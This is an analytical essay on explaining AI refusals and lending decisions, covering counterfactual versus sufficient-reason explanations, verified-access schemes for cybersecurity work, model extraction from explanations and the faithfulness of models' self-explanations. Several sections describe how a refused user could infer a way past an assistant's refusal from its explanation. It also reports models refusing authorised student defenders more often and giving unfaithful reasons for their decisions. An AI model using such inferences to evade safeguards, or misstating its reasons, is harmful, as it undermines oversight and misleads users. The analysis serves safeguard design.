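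The starting date of the right under Article 86 is not entirely clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026. The Act applies from 2 August 2026 with specified exceptions, and Article 86 is not among them, so on a plain reading the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. A refused applicant may therefore find the right hard to use before then.

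### What both kinds of notice assume

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan replied to the case for counterfactuals. They grouped the American notice and the counterfactual together as "feature-highlighting explanations", because each picks out only a few features of a case. They objected that both kinds rest on assumptions that often fail.

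One assumption behind explaining what would change a decision is that a person can act to change the feature in question. "Raise your income" describes a result, and the usual ways of achieving it affect other features. The applicant in the loan example might take a better-paid job and lose points with another lender for having just started it. The choice of distance measure matters too. A computer may treat 7,000 more income and 2,000 less debt as modest steps, but a person caring for a sick parent may be unable to earn the extra 7,000.

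Explanations of this kind also leave out the rest of a person's life. The applicant could clear the debts by emptying a savings account and then have nothing left for an emergency. The explanations are also reliable only if the model stays the same and behaves simply. A lender may raise its cutoff while the applicant is saving. In a complicated model, more income might help up to a point and then hurt, so an applicant who overshoots the target would be refused again.

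A lender could avoid some of these problems by learning more about each applicant. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would then require lenders to pry into their lives. Lenders who don't pry have to guess which features to highlight, and the law gives them a great deal of power over that choice. A longer explanation would leave them less room to choose, but it would expose more of the model, which lenders want to keep hidden.

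These criticisms apply to both forms, but more strongly to counterfactuals. A list of principal reasons doesn't predict later decisions, so it remains true if the model changes. A counterfactual about last month's decision also remains true, but people are likely to read it as a promise about the next one. A lender can reduce that risk by adding the date and stating that its criteria may change.

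### Testing the advice

In 2025, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos at Harvard tested one of these worries in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. They studied recourse, the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision, in cases where the model lacks important information about the person's life. In their example, an applicant learns that 10,000 dollars more income would get her the loan, but she can't work extra shifts because of childcare. The counterfactual doesn't mention other routes she might have had.

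In the experiments, online participants played career counsellors for students who had been turned down for internships. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in four skills, and a simple weighted formula determined who got in. The participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star. They had to get the student accepted quickly, because the students were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. The formula did not include this urgency.

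Some rejection letters gave a counterfactual, the most similar CV that would have succeeded. Others gave "reason codes", the three most important skills in order. On some timetables, following the letter led to acceptance in two semesters, the fastest possible. On the others, which the researchers called misaligned, following the letter took three semesters although two were possible.

| Comparison | Accepted | Semesters needed, misaligned timetable |
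|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual / reason codes | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Experiment 2: bar chart of importance / reason codes | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals / reason codes | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not make participants significantly more likely to succeed, and they took longer to succeed when the timetable did not suit the advice. Most participants followed the counterfactual. With reason codes, more participants weighed the deadline against the skills and chose a less important skill that they could fit in sooner. When the timetable suited the advice, participants given the counterfactual were slightly faster, taking 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

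The third experiment is more favourable to counterfactuals than the emphasis on speed suggests. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points. The semester averages include only students who got in, so fewer students got in with reason codes, but those who did got in sooner. A student about to be evicted might accept that trade, but many loan applicants would rather wait than be refused twice.

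Participants' preferences didn't match these results. In every experiment, about three-quarters preferred the alternative to reason codes, even when it was the bar chart, which didn't improve acceptance and slowed people down slightly. The drink-driving experiments found a similar gap between what people liked and how well they did.

The reason codes in this study ranked the skills by their weight in the formula. They described part of the general rule and would have been the same for any applicant to that internship, so they were not sufficient reasons. The study supports telling people something about the rule so that they can fit it to their own lives. That is also an argument for giving a full sufficient reason, but nobody in the study received one. The formula was artificial, and the participants did not face the rejection themselves. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that their positive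 findings may not carry over to real decisions. They argue that the failure of counterfactuals in such a simple setting still counts, because real lives involve more that a model leaves out.

### When the decision-maker wants you to succeed

Lenders have a reason, which developers of AI assistants often lack, to give refused applicants useful counterfactuals. A lender usually gains when a refused applicant improves, because someone who pays off debts and comes back is a safer borrower and the lender earns interest on the loan. The lender can also check the improvement against payslips and credit records. A developer has no such interest in helping someone who was refused instructions for a weapon qualify for them, especially if the person can do so by telling a different story.

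But some changes improve the score without making the applicant more likely to repay. The applicant with debts of 12,000 could pay off 2,500 from earnings, or borrow 2,500 from a brother until the loan comes through. If the lender can't see the brother's loan, either would meet the debt condition, but only paying from earnings would make repayment more likely. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a helpful alternative for a person who can't earn more, which is to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. This is harder to classify, because a lender might regard it as gaming when the person spends exactly as much as before.

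Which explanation is safer depends on how closely the stated condition is tied to what the lender cares about. If the condition is a lower total debt and the lender can verify it, publishing the cutoff does little harm. If the condition is a weak sign of reliability, such as using a particular type of card, people can copy it and it will stop predicting reliability. Employers face the same problem, because an applicant can paste the word "statistics" into a CV without taking a statistics course that would make them better at the job.

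Public benefits are different because an agency doesn't want people to become eligible by giving away their savings. The agency should still tell a refused claimant that the reason was savings above the limit, since the record may be wrong or the money may belong to someone else. But when an agency uses a model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, a precise counterfactual would show a dishonest claimant which details to alter. The agency is then much more like an assistant refusing a dangerous request than a bank refusing a loan.

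## What an explanation reveals to someone trying to get round a refusal

An assistant usually can't tell a thief from the phone owner's brother, so it matters what a thief could do with its explanation. Counterfactual explanations seem more dangerous than sufficient reasons because they name something that would have worked. Sufficient reasons also give away information, and how much depends on how exact they are.

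### Working out the rule from one reply

Suppose a listener knows the four features in the locked-phone example but not how the assistant combines them. The features are working steps (A), another person's phone (B), verified permission (C) and a stated intent to harm (D). The original request had the first two but not the last two (A=1, B=1, C=0, D=0).

The sufficient reason is "I refuse whenever someone asks for working steps for another person's phone without verified permission." Two of the 16 possible inputs fit that description, and the assistant has just refused one of them. The listener learns only that the assistant would also refuse the other, which is the same request with a threat added (D=1), and this doesn't help a thief get round the refusal.

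The counterfactual is "If you had verified permission, I would have given you the steps." It also reveals the decision on one new input, A=1, B=1, C=1 and D=0, but for this input the assistant gives the steps. The thief is looking for an input that gets an answer, and only the counterfactual reveals one.

The comparison changes if the listener knows that the sufficient reason is minimal. A and B alone are then not enough for a refusal, so the assistant must answer some input with A=1 and B=1. It refuses all such inputs with C=0, so the one it answers must have C=1:

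$$\{A,B\} \text{ insufficient and } \{A,B,\neg C\} \text{ sufficient} \;\Rightarrow\; f(1,1,1,d) = \text{answer for some } d.$$

The listener has deduced that verified permission can lead to an answer, although the assistant never said so. The deduction doesn't determine D, but few people would try the version with the threat first. Dropping B instead shows that the assistant answers at least one request about a phone that isn't another person's, and dropping A shows that it answers at least one request that doesn't ask for working steps.

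Counting the possible rules gives a rough measure of how much each reply reveals. Four yes/no features allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different rules, and half of them lead to a refusal of the original request.

| What the listener learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Only that the assistant refuses | 32,768 |
| The three facts guarantee a refusal | 16,384 |
| Verified permission would have led to an answer | 16,384 |
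| The three facts guarantee a refusal, and all three are needed | 6,912 |
| The three facts are the only minimal sufficient reason | 2,048 |

An assistant gives the last of these explanations if it adds that it had no other reason to refuse. Because the two forms are dual, this is equivalent to listing every minimal counterfactual. The user then knows that changing A, B or C alone would reverse the decision and that changing D alone would not.

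Real listeners find some rules more plausible than others, and ruling out a rule doesn't by itself get anyone into a phone. Still, the count shows that how much an explanation reveals depends on its precision as well as its form. A developer who switches from counterfactuals to exact sufficient reasons may reveal more.

An assistant can make either kind of explanation reveal less. It can give a sufficient reason without making clear whether every fact in it is needed, or a counterfactual that is far from the decision boundary. For example, "I would have explained how phone locks work in general" describes a request that the assistant would accept but that would be little help to a thief.

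When a decision depends on a number, an exact sufficient reason can reveal the same cutoff as an exact counterfactual. Suppose a lender's only rule is an income cutoff of 35,000. "We decline every application with an income below 35,000" and "we would have approved you at 35,000" both disclose the cutoff, but an American notice that lists only "income" does not.

### Claims and proof

Revealing a condition for getting help is dangerous only if the wrong person can meet it. In a chat, the user writes nearly everything the assistant reads, so a thief can claim to own a phone as easily as its owner can. If the assistant accepts such claims, an explanation that mentions ownership helps both equally.

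A verifiable condition is one that a person must prove rather than just assert. In the phone rule, the user's message determines A, B and D, but C is supposed to come from somewhere else, such as a record that the owner confirmed the request. A thief who learns that C matters can't use that information, but the brother can if the company offers a way to verify permission.

What an explanation reveals matters more than which of the two forms it takes. Suppose an assistant releases some information to anyone who claims to be a nurse. "If you had said you were a nurse, I would have helped" and "I refuse because you haven't said you are a nurse" both reveal the condition, for the same reason as in the phone example. Neither wording makes the condition safe to disclose, so the developer has to keep it vague, stop relying on it, or start checking it.

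Checking a condition works when honest people can meet it much more easily than dishonest people can. Requiring a hospital account works reasonably well for nurses, but badly for a retired nurse or one who works for a small charity. A verifiable condition can therefore protect information and still exclude people with a good reason to want it.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot programme that reduces refusals of computer security requests for people who verify their identity. Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing in this field. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break in.

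In April, OpenAI began expanding its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria such as identity checks, so that the company doesn't decide arbitrarily who has a legitimate use. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive capabilities.

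OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces a refusal that users outside the programme could receive. The message says that the system flagged the chat for a possible cybersecurity risk. It suggests that users "try rephrasing" the request if the flag seems wrong, or join the programme to get authorised for security work.

People with bad intentions can rephrase a request as easily as anyone else. But the message reveals very little to them, because it doesn't identify the words that caused the flag or guarantee that any other wording will pass. The advice to join the programme is much more specific, but OpenAI can safely give it because a false claim isn't enough to get in. It points honest defenders to a real way to get help, and an impostor who reads it learns that they would have to pass a check.

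The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), it has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August, when OpenAI also announced plans to make it harder for unauthorised users to join. OpenAI sets out the current terms on its help pages.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions |
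| Intended work | Sorting and patching vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Fewer refusals on | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Those models, the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |

A Blue user who wants fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra must belong to an organisation with Red access and have Red switched on. Even a Red organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

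An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on extra account security, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI then reviews the application, and approval is not automatic. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. The reduced refusals are off by default, so users must turn them on.

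Telling a user "If you had verified your identity, I would have helped" would therefore overstate what verification achieves. Someone could pass the identity check and still fail the review, choose the wrong model or forget the setting. Even for approved defenders, OpenAI's safeguards in May still blocked help with stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. It would be more accurate to say that joining the programme may reduce refusals for authorised defensive work.

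Checking a passport confirms who someone is, but not whether a company has hired them to test its network. OpenAI relies partly on its rules and on monitoring for misuse to cover that gap. A verified user can still lie about having permission, but it is riskier because they do so under their own name.

People who fail verification also get little explanation. According to OpenAI, its support staff cannot override a failed check or give details about the tests involved. The company presumably worries about leakage here as well, since a list of failed tests would help someone with forged documents. But honest applicants can fail too. OpenAI has removed access from some Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and told the affected users to reapply with no guarantee of approval. The programme is also unavailable in some regions, and a 17-year-old learning to defend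 a school network can't join.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Each explanation reveals a small part of the decision rule, so someone who collects many of them can work out most of it. Researchers use the terms "model extraction" and "reconstruction" for building a copy of a model from its responses. People might do this to use a commercial model without paying for it, or to study how the original decides.

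Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this on three small neural networks. One predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, another whether an offender would reoffend, and the third whether a credit-card customer would default. The copier received the model's decision and one counterfactual for each query, then trained a new model on all the results. Aïvodji and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agreed.

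| Model | Decisions only | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81% (8,059 queries) | 92% | 94–95% |
| Reoffending | 71–85% (1,192 queries) | 90–91% | 92–94% |
| Credit default | 89% (4,948 queries) | 98% | 98–99% |

Counterfactuals are so informative because each query gives two examples, one on each side of the decision boundary and usually close together. A decision alone shows only which side one case is on, and that case may be far from the boundary.

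The decisions-only copies may be a weak point of comparison. The copy of the credit model correctly predicted whether a customer would default 77.9% of the time. Since about 78% of the customers in those records did not default, a copy that predicted "no default" for everyone would have done about as well. Part of the gap in the table may therefore be due to poor training of the decisions-only copies.

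The main result also assumes the copier has realistic records to use as queries. When Aïvodji and colleagues replaced these with random profiles for the income model, fidelity after 1,000 queries fell to 84–86%. That was still higher than the fidelity of the decisions-only copy, which used realistic records and eight times as many queries.

The copy's fidelity rose further when each query returned several different counterfactuals. This is a problem for lenders, because counterfactuals are also more useful to applicants when they offer several ways to get approved. Aïvodji and colleagues expect a trade-off between giving realistic explanations and protecting the model. They also doubt that monitoring would catch someone copying the model, since a few hundred queries can look like ordinary use.

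*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how the error in such a copy depends on the number of counterfactual queries. The result is exact for the expected error if the decision boundary is convex (has no inward dents) and the explanations are the closest counterfactuals. For a common type of neural network, the guarantee is probabilistic. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) proposes a method for copying a model with few queries, since the copy can otherwise fit those few examples too closely.

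The 2025 paper also points out that applicants with a good copy of a lender's model could estimate their chances without submitting sensitive data or making a formal application that might lower their credit score. This isn't the kind of leakage that matters for refusals, because avoiding a hopeless application doesn't give anyone money they shouldn't have.

These results are a poor guide to chat assistants. The three models in the 2020 experiments used between 8 and 23 listed features, and chat messages have no such list, so a few hundred explanations are unlikely to yield a good copy of the whole boundary between what an assistant answers and what it refuses. But a thief needs only one request that produces the unlocking steps.

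### When people act on the explanation

A lender may want applicants to act on what they learn, as with the borrower who pays off debts and comes back. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, model this as a game. The lender moves first by choosing a decision policy $\pi$ and a set of counterfactual explanations. Each refused person receives one of them and follows it if

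$$b(\pi, x') - c(x, x') \geq b(\pi, x),$$

where $x$ is the person's present situation, $x'$ is the suggested one, $b$ is the probability of approval and $c$ is the cost of the change. Someone who is certain to fail now and certain to succeed afterwards will act if the cost is at most 1.

Among the changes a person would be willing to make, the lender suggests the one that most increases the chance of repayment, rather than the easiest one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that this is likely to serve the person better in the long run because it improves their finances more. An applicant who needs the loan next month might reasonably prefer the easier change.

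Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also limit the number of different explanations the lender gives. Without a limit, someone could apply under many different profiles and use the explanations to reconstruct the whole policy. Finding the best set of explanations within the limit is NP-hard, but a simple method that adds one explanation at a time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible benefit to the lender.

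They tried this on real loan and credit-card records, limiting the number of explanations to 5% of the possible applicant profiles, which meant 20 for the 400 profiles in the loan data and 160 for the 3,200 in the credit-card data. In simulations on both datasets, the lender did better with their explanations than with none or with ones chosen to minimise applicants' effort. On the loan data, much of the advantage remained when applicants often learned a second explanation, as they might by comparing letters.

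Explanations alone had less effect in the credit-card data, where most people did not improve. Some important facts in that data, such as past overdue payments, cannot be undone. Many more people improved when the lender also optimised its policy, but the optimised policy can refuse someone the lender would otherwise have accepted, because that person could reach a better situation.

All these gains depend on the assumption that a person who reaches the suggested situation is as likely to repay as anyone already in it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption is likely to fail in practice. It fails, for example, if applicants hide debts.

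The assumption fails badly for an assistant that accepts users' claims without checking them, because users can lie about their purpose without changing it. The economic case for openness therefore applies to assistants mainly when someone checks that the user meets the condition.

### The case against vague refusals

Vague refusals may burden honest users most, which is a serious argument for explaining refusals precisely even though explanations leak information about the rule. An honest user often makes one request and, after a vague refusal, either gives up or has to guess what went wrong. A determined attacker is willing to keep trying and learns something from every yes or no, even without an explanation. In the phone example, 15 more requests would reveal the entire rule. OpenAI concedes part of this argument when it writes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction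 for good-faith work".

The copying experiments support the claim that decisions alone leak information, but they also suggest that explanations save a copier a lot of work, since 250 queries with counterfactuals worked better than thousands without them. Repeated attempts take time and give the developer more chances to notice a pattern. A chat message also has far more possible versions than the 16 cases in the phone example, so a precise hint can spare an attacker a long search.

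A refusal can include an explanation that gives attackers little extra help. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who could read every refusal sent to an AI agent. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when refusals came without explanations, and 39.3% when explanations followed hand-written rules. With a system that had learned what to block and how to explain it, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time and the agent finished more legitimate tasks.

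How much leakage is acceptable depends on what the refusal protects. Leakage hardly matters for a bank assistant's rule against discussing recipes, but when a request concerns a dangerous pathogen, even a small increase in an attacker's chances may be too much. Absolute refusals help here because the assistant can state the exact rule without revealing a condition about the user that would get the request answered. Even a listener who knows that the stated reason is minimal can deduce only that the assistant answers some requests for other things.

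## Whether explanations match how the model decides

An explanation can help an honest user or a thief only if it describes the model's decision correctly. Most explanations of refusals come from the model itself, and they may be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested these self-explanations on simpler decisions than refusals, such as guessing a person's income from their age and education.

### What researchers measure

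Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. They can't measure faithfulness directly, because that would require a trusted record of what drove the model's decision.

For a counterfactual explanation the check is simple. Validity is the property that the stated change does reverse the decision when someone tests it. Suppose a model explains $N$ decisions, and its explanation of the decision on case $x_i$ describes an altered case $x'_i$. The validity rate is the share of altered cases that get a different decision:

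$$\text{validity rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't.

A counterfactual can be valid but nearly useless. "If you had asked for a cake recipe, I would have helped" is valid for the locked-phone refusal, but the user learns nothing about phones from it. Some researchers therefore also measure how much larger the change is than necessary.

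Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. The observer, who may be a person or another model, sees a case and the model's decision, then guesses what the model would decide about a slightly different case. If reading the explanation improves the guesses, the explanation contained information about the model. The measure applies to any kind of explanation. For example, an observer who reads "I refuse working steps for other people's phones without verified permission" should predict another refusal when the phone is a different brand.

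Randomness complicates both measures. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that a model can give different answers and different explanations when given the same input twice. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how the model decides. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so the request may change the decision being explained.

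### Asking for the smallest change

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report the most exact test of the counterfactuals that models write about their own decisions in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, to judge whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a house cost more than 1.5 million dollars, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and education for the income task.

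Each dataset contained every possible combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers ran a model on all of them to map its entire decision boundary, which nobody can do for open-ended text. They then showed the model one of its decisions and asked it to change the case so that it would decide the other way. They tested the altered case in a new conversation so that the earlier answer could not influence the result.

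They also measured how far each valid counterfactual overshot the boundary:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*),$$

where $x'$ is the model's altered case and $x^*$ is the closest case that really gets a different decision. The largest possible distance is 1, so an excess of 0.5 means going too far by half the width of the dataset.

When the models were free to make any change, they changed more than they needed to. Every counterfactual from o3 was valid, but those for the heart disease data overshot by 0.50 on average. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of the time it described the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A counterfactual this extreme would be of little use to a refused borrower.

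In separate runs, the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work and told the models how they would measure its size.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity, income data | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Closest case found exactly, all data | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's excess distance: income / houses / heart disease | 0.16 / 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02 |

Most of the changes were now too small to reverse the decision. The few that worked were very close to the boundary, largely because the original case was already close to it. A borrower who relied on such an explanation might raise their income by the stated amount and be refused again, whereas the advice that overshot would have worked.

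Mayne and colleagues got nearly the same results when they reworded the request twenty times or used three other measures of distance, though they ran these checks on only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. An unstable decision boundary was not the main cause of the failures, because 91.4% of that model's failed counterfactuals on the income data failed under all 50 wordings of the task. Poor arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for the strongest model, o3, which correctly picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

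The researchers' diagnosis is that models don't predict their own behaviour. In 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, it compared distances correctly but never considered whether its own decision would change, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Nothing in standard training rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

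Thirty samples from one model are weak evidence for this diagnosis, and a follow-up test suggests that it is also incomplete. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own decision for each candidate, its validity on the house data rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions they looked at were wrong. Reminding the model to consider its own behaviour was not enough, because it was also bad at predicting that behaviour. All seven models are at least a year and a half old, so current ones may do better.

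### Larger models, better-looking prompts

Larger models are better at finding edits that change their own decisions, at least among small and medium models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. They then edited each text to try to reverse their own label, and judged the edited version afresh. Validity, the share of edits that reversed the label, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Kalyvas and colleagues call this measure faithfulness.

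That trend can't continue for long, because at 12 points per doubling, the six doublings from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters already cover 72 of the 100 points available. In the 2025 boundary study, where the smallest model had 27 billion parameters, Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals.

The edits in the newer study also stayed close to the original texts, which might suggest that larger models can find small changes that work. But Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much text changed and could not locate the decision boundary. A short edit can still go far past that boundary. For example, replacing "terrible" with "great" changes one word but may turn a very negative review into a very positive one.

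One prompt in the study asked the model to name the key evidence for its decision and then edit only that evidence to reverse the decision. These edits were smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the decision less often. Asking for reasons first made the explanations look more sensible to people but made them less accurate about how the model decides. A developer who chose between explanations by asking human raters which sounded best could easily pick the less accurate kind.

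Whether a counterfactual is found valid also depends on the conversation in which it is tested. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested each counterfactual from seven open models twice, once in a new conversation and once with the original decision and the request for a counterfactual still in context. Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals about people's incomes were valid 67% of the time in a new conversation and 99% of the time in the original one. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on school mathematics, the figures were 0% and 86%.

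In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that its own answer would become 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given the problem in a new conversation.

Keeping the old conversation did not always raise validity. Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 90% to 77% on hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or medical treatment. Still, the large differences are a reason for caution when a refused user is told "I would help if you had permission", adds the permission in the same chat and gets help. The model may only be staying consistent with what it just wrote, and might refuse the same request from someone who included the permission from the start.

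In the figures reported by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, a developer's larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often than its smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons across six datasets. This fits the finding of Kalyvas and colleagues, but the first version of the Dehghanighobadi paper said that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often.

### Predicting refusals

To write a counterfactual, a model has to find a request it would answer. Predicting its response to a given request should be easier. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such predictions with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation.

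| Model | All requests | Refused 20–40% of the time | Refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The models usually predicted their own decisions correctly, except on requests that they refused inconsistently. With three wordings, a request is inconsistent if the model refused one or two of them. Someone who always guessed the more common response to each of these requests would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2's predictions were barely more accurate than that, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were only somewhat more accurate.

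Gondil argues that this is not purely a failure of self-knowledge, since variable behaviour is harder for anyone to predict. That is fair, but it doesn't help the refused user. A useful counterfactual describes a small change to a refused request, and small changes are the most likely to produce a request that the model treats inconsistently. The figures below 80% are therefore a better guide to how reliable such explanations are than the 95.7%.

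Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence ratings are somewhat useful for judging its predictions. It gave its highest rating to 85% of them, and 98.3% of those were correct. GPT-5.2's ratings don't help, since it made 80% of its errors at the highest rating. Accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, and when only full ones count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops to 56.8%. The model often predicted that it would refuse, but not whether the refusal would be partial or full.

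A correct prediction of a refusal doesn't show that the model can identify the reason for it. For example, the models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused requests from student cyber-defenders more often when the students stated that they were authorised. Among requests that contained a word such as "exploit", the models refused 50.0% of those with such a statement and 28.7% of those without one.

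If one of these models had told a student, "I would help if you were authorised," the explanation would have been false of the model, even though it sounds like a rule a careful developer would write. The model had refused students who had already written "I'm on the blue team," which met that condition as far as a chat allows. For some students, the accurate counterfactual was "I would have helped if you hadn't mentioned your authorisation."

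The evidence for that version is that refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements, but this fall may overstate the statements' effect. They describe rewording the refused requests. If they reran only those, chance alone would lower the rate, because some refused requests would be answered on a second try, while the answered ones would not be tried again. The models also date from 2024, and they reacted to claims of authorisation, not to proof of it.

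A true sufficient reason would also have been hard to give. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that checked only for security keywords or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. An explanation such as "I refused because you wrote 'exploit'" would therefore have left out most of what mattered, and there may have been no short list of facts that guaranteed a refusal.

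### Whether stated reasons predict behaviour

Most explanations of refusals give a reason in ordinary prose, such as "this could help someone break into a phone". This is rarely a complete sufficient reason, but it should still help an observer predict the model's behaviour. The evidence for self-explanations is more favourable on this point.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, business, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in most pairs came from real records and differed in one or two features. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted each tested model's decision on the altered case, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The researchers then calculated what share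 of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5/20, or 25%. The real gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

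The more negative 2025 result is compatible with this one. An explanation such as "High blood pressure counted against this patient" helps an observer predict the decision on a patient with much lower pressure, even if the model can't state its cutoff.

An observer might also have learned as much from any sensible explanation, whether or not the model itself wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from a different developer's model that had made the same decision. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. Models' explanations of their own decisions do seem to contain some information that outsiders lack, but a competent outsider could have written most of what makes those explanations useful.

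Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. This principle has the form of a sufficient reason, since it implies the same choice whoever is in the road. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men, so one altered case was enough to refute its explanation.

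Moral dilemmas produced the smallest gain of any dataset, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. Li and colleagues found that assistants mostly justify refusals in moral terms, so the gain for refusals may be small too. A reason that a model gives for nearly every refusal also does little to help people predict which requests it will refuse.

People may benefit less from explanations than these model observers did. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a test in which 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A user who reads a fluent reason for a refusal may likewise feel that they understand the assistant's rule, even if they can predict its decisions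 hardly any better than before.

### Reasons found by testing

Researchers can ask a model what it relied on, or they can alter parts of the input and record which changes affect the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later study by the same pair, compared both approaches using three small open models that answered questions about a passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to an observer's accuracy.

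| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentence that mattered most in testing | 10 to 17 points |
| The single word or phrase that mattered most in testing | −1 to 1 point |
| The tested evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | About 2 points |
| A reason the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 points |

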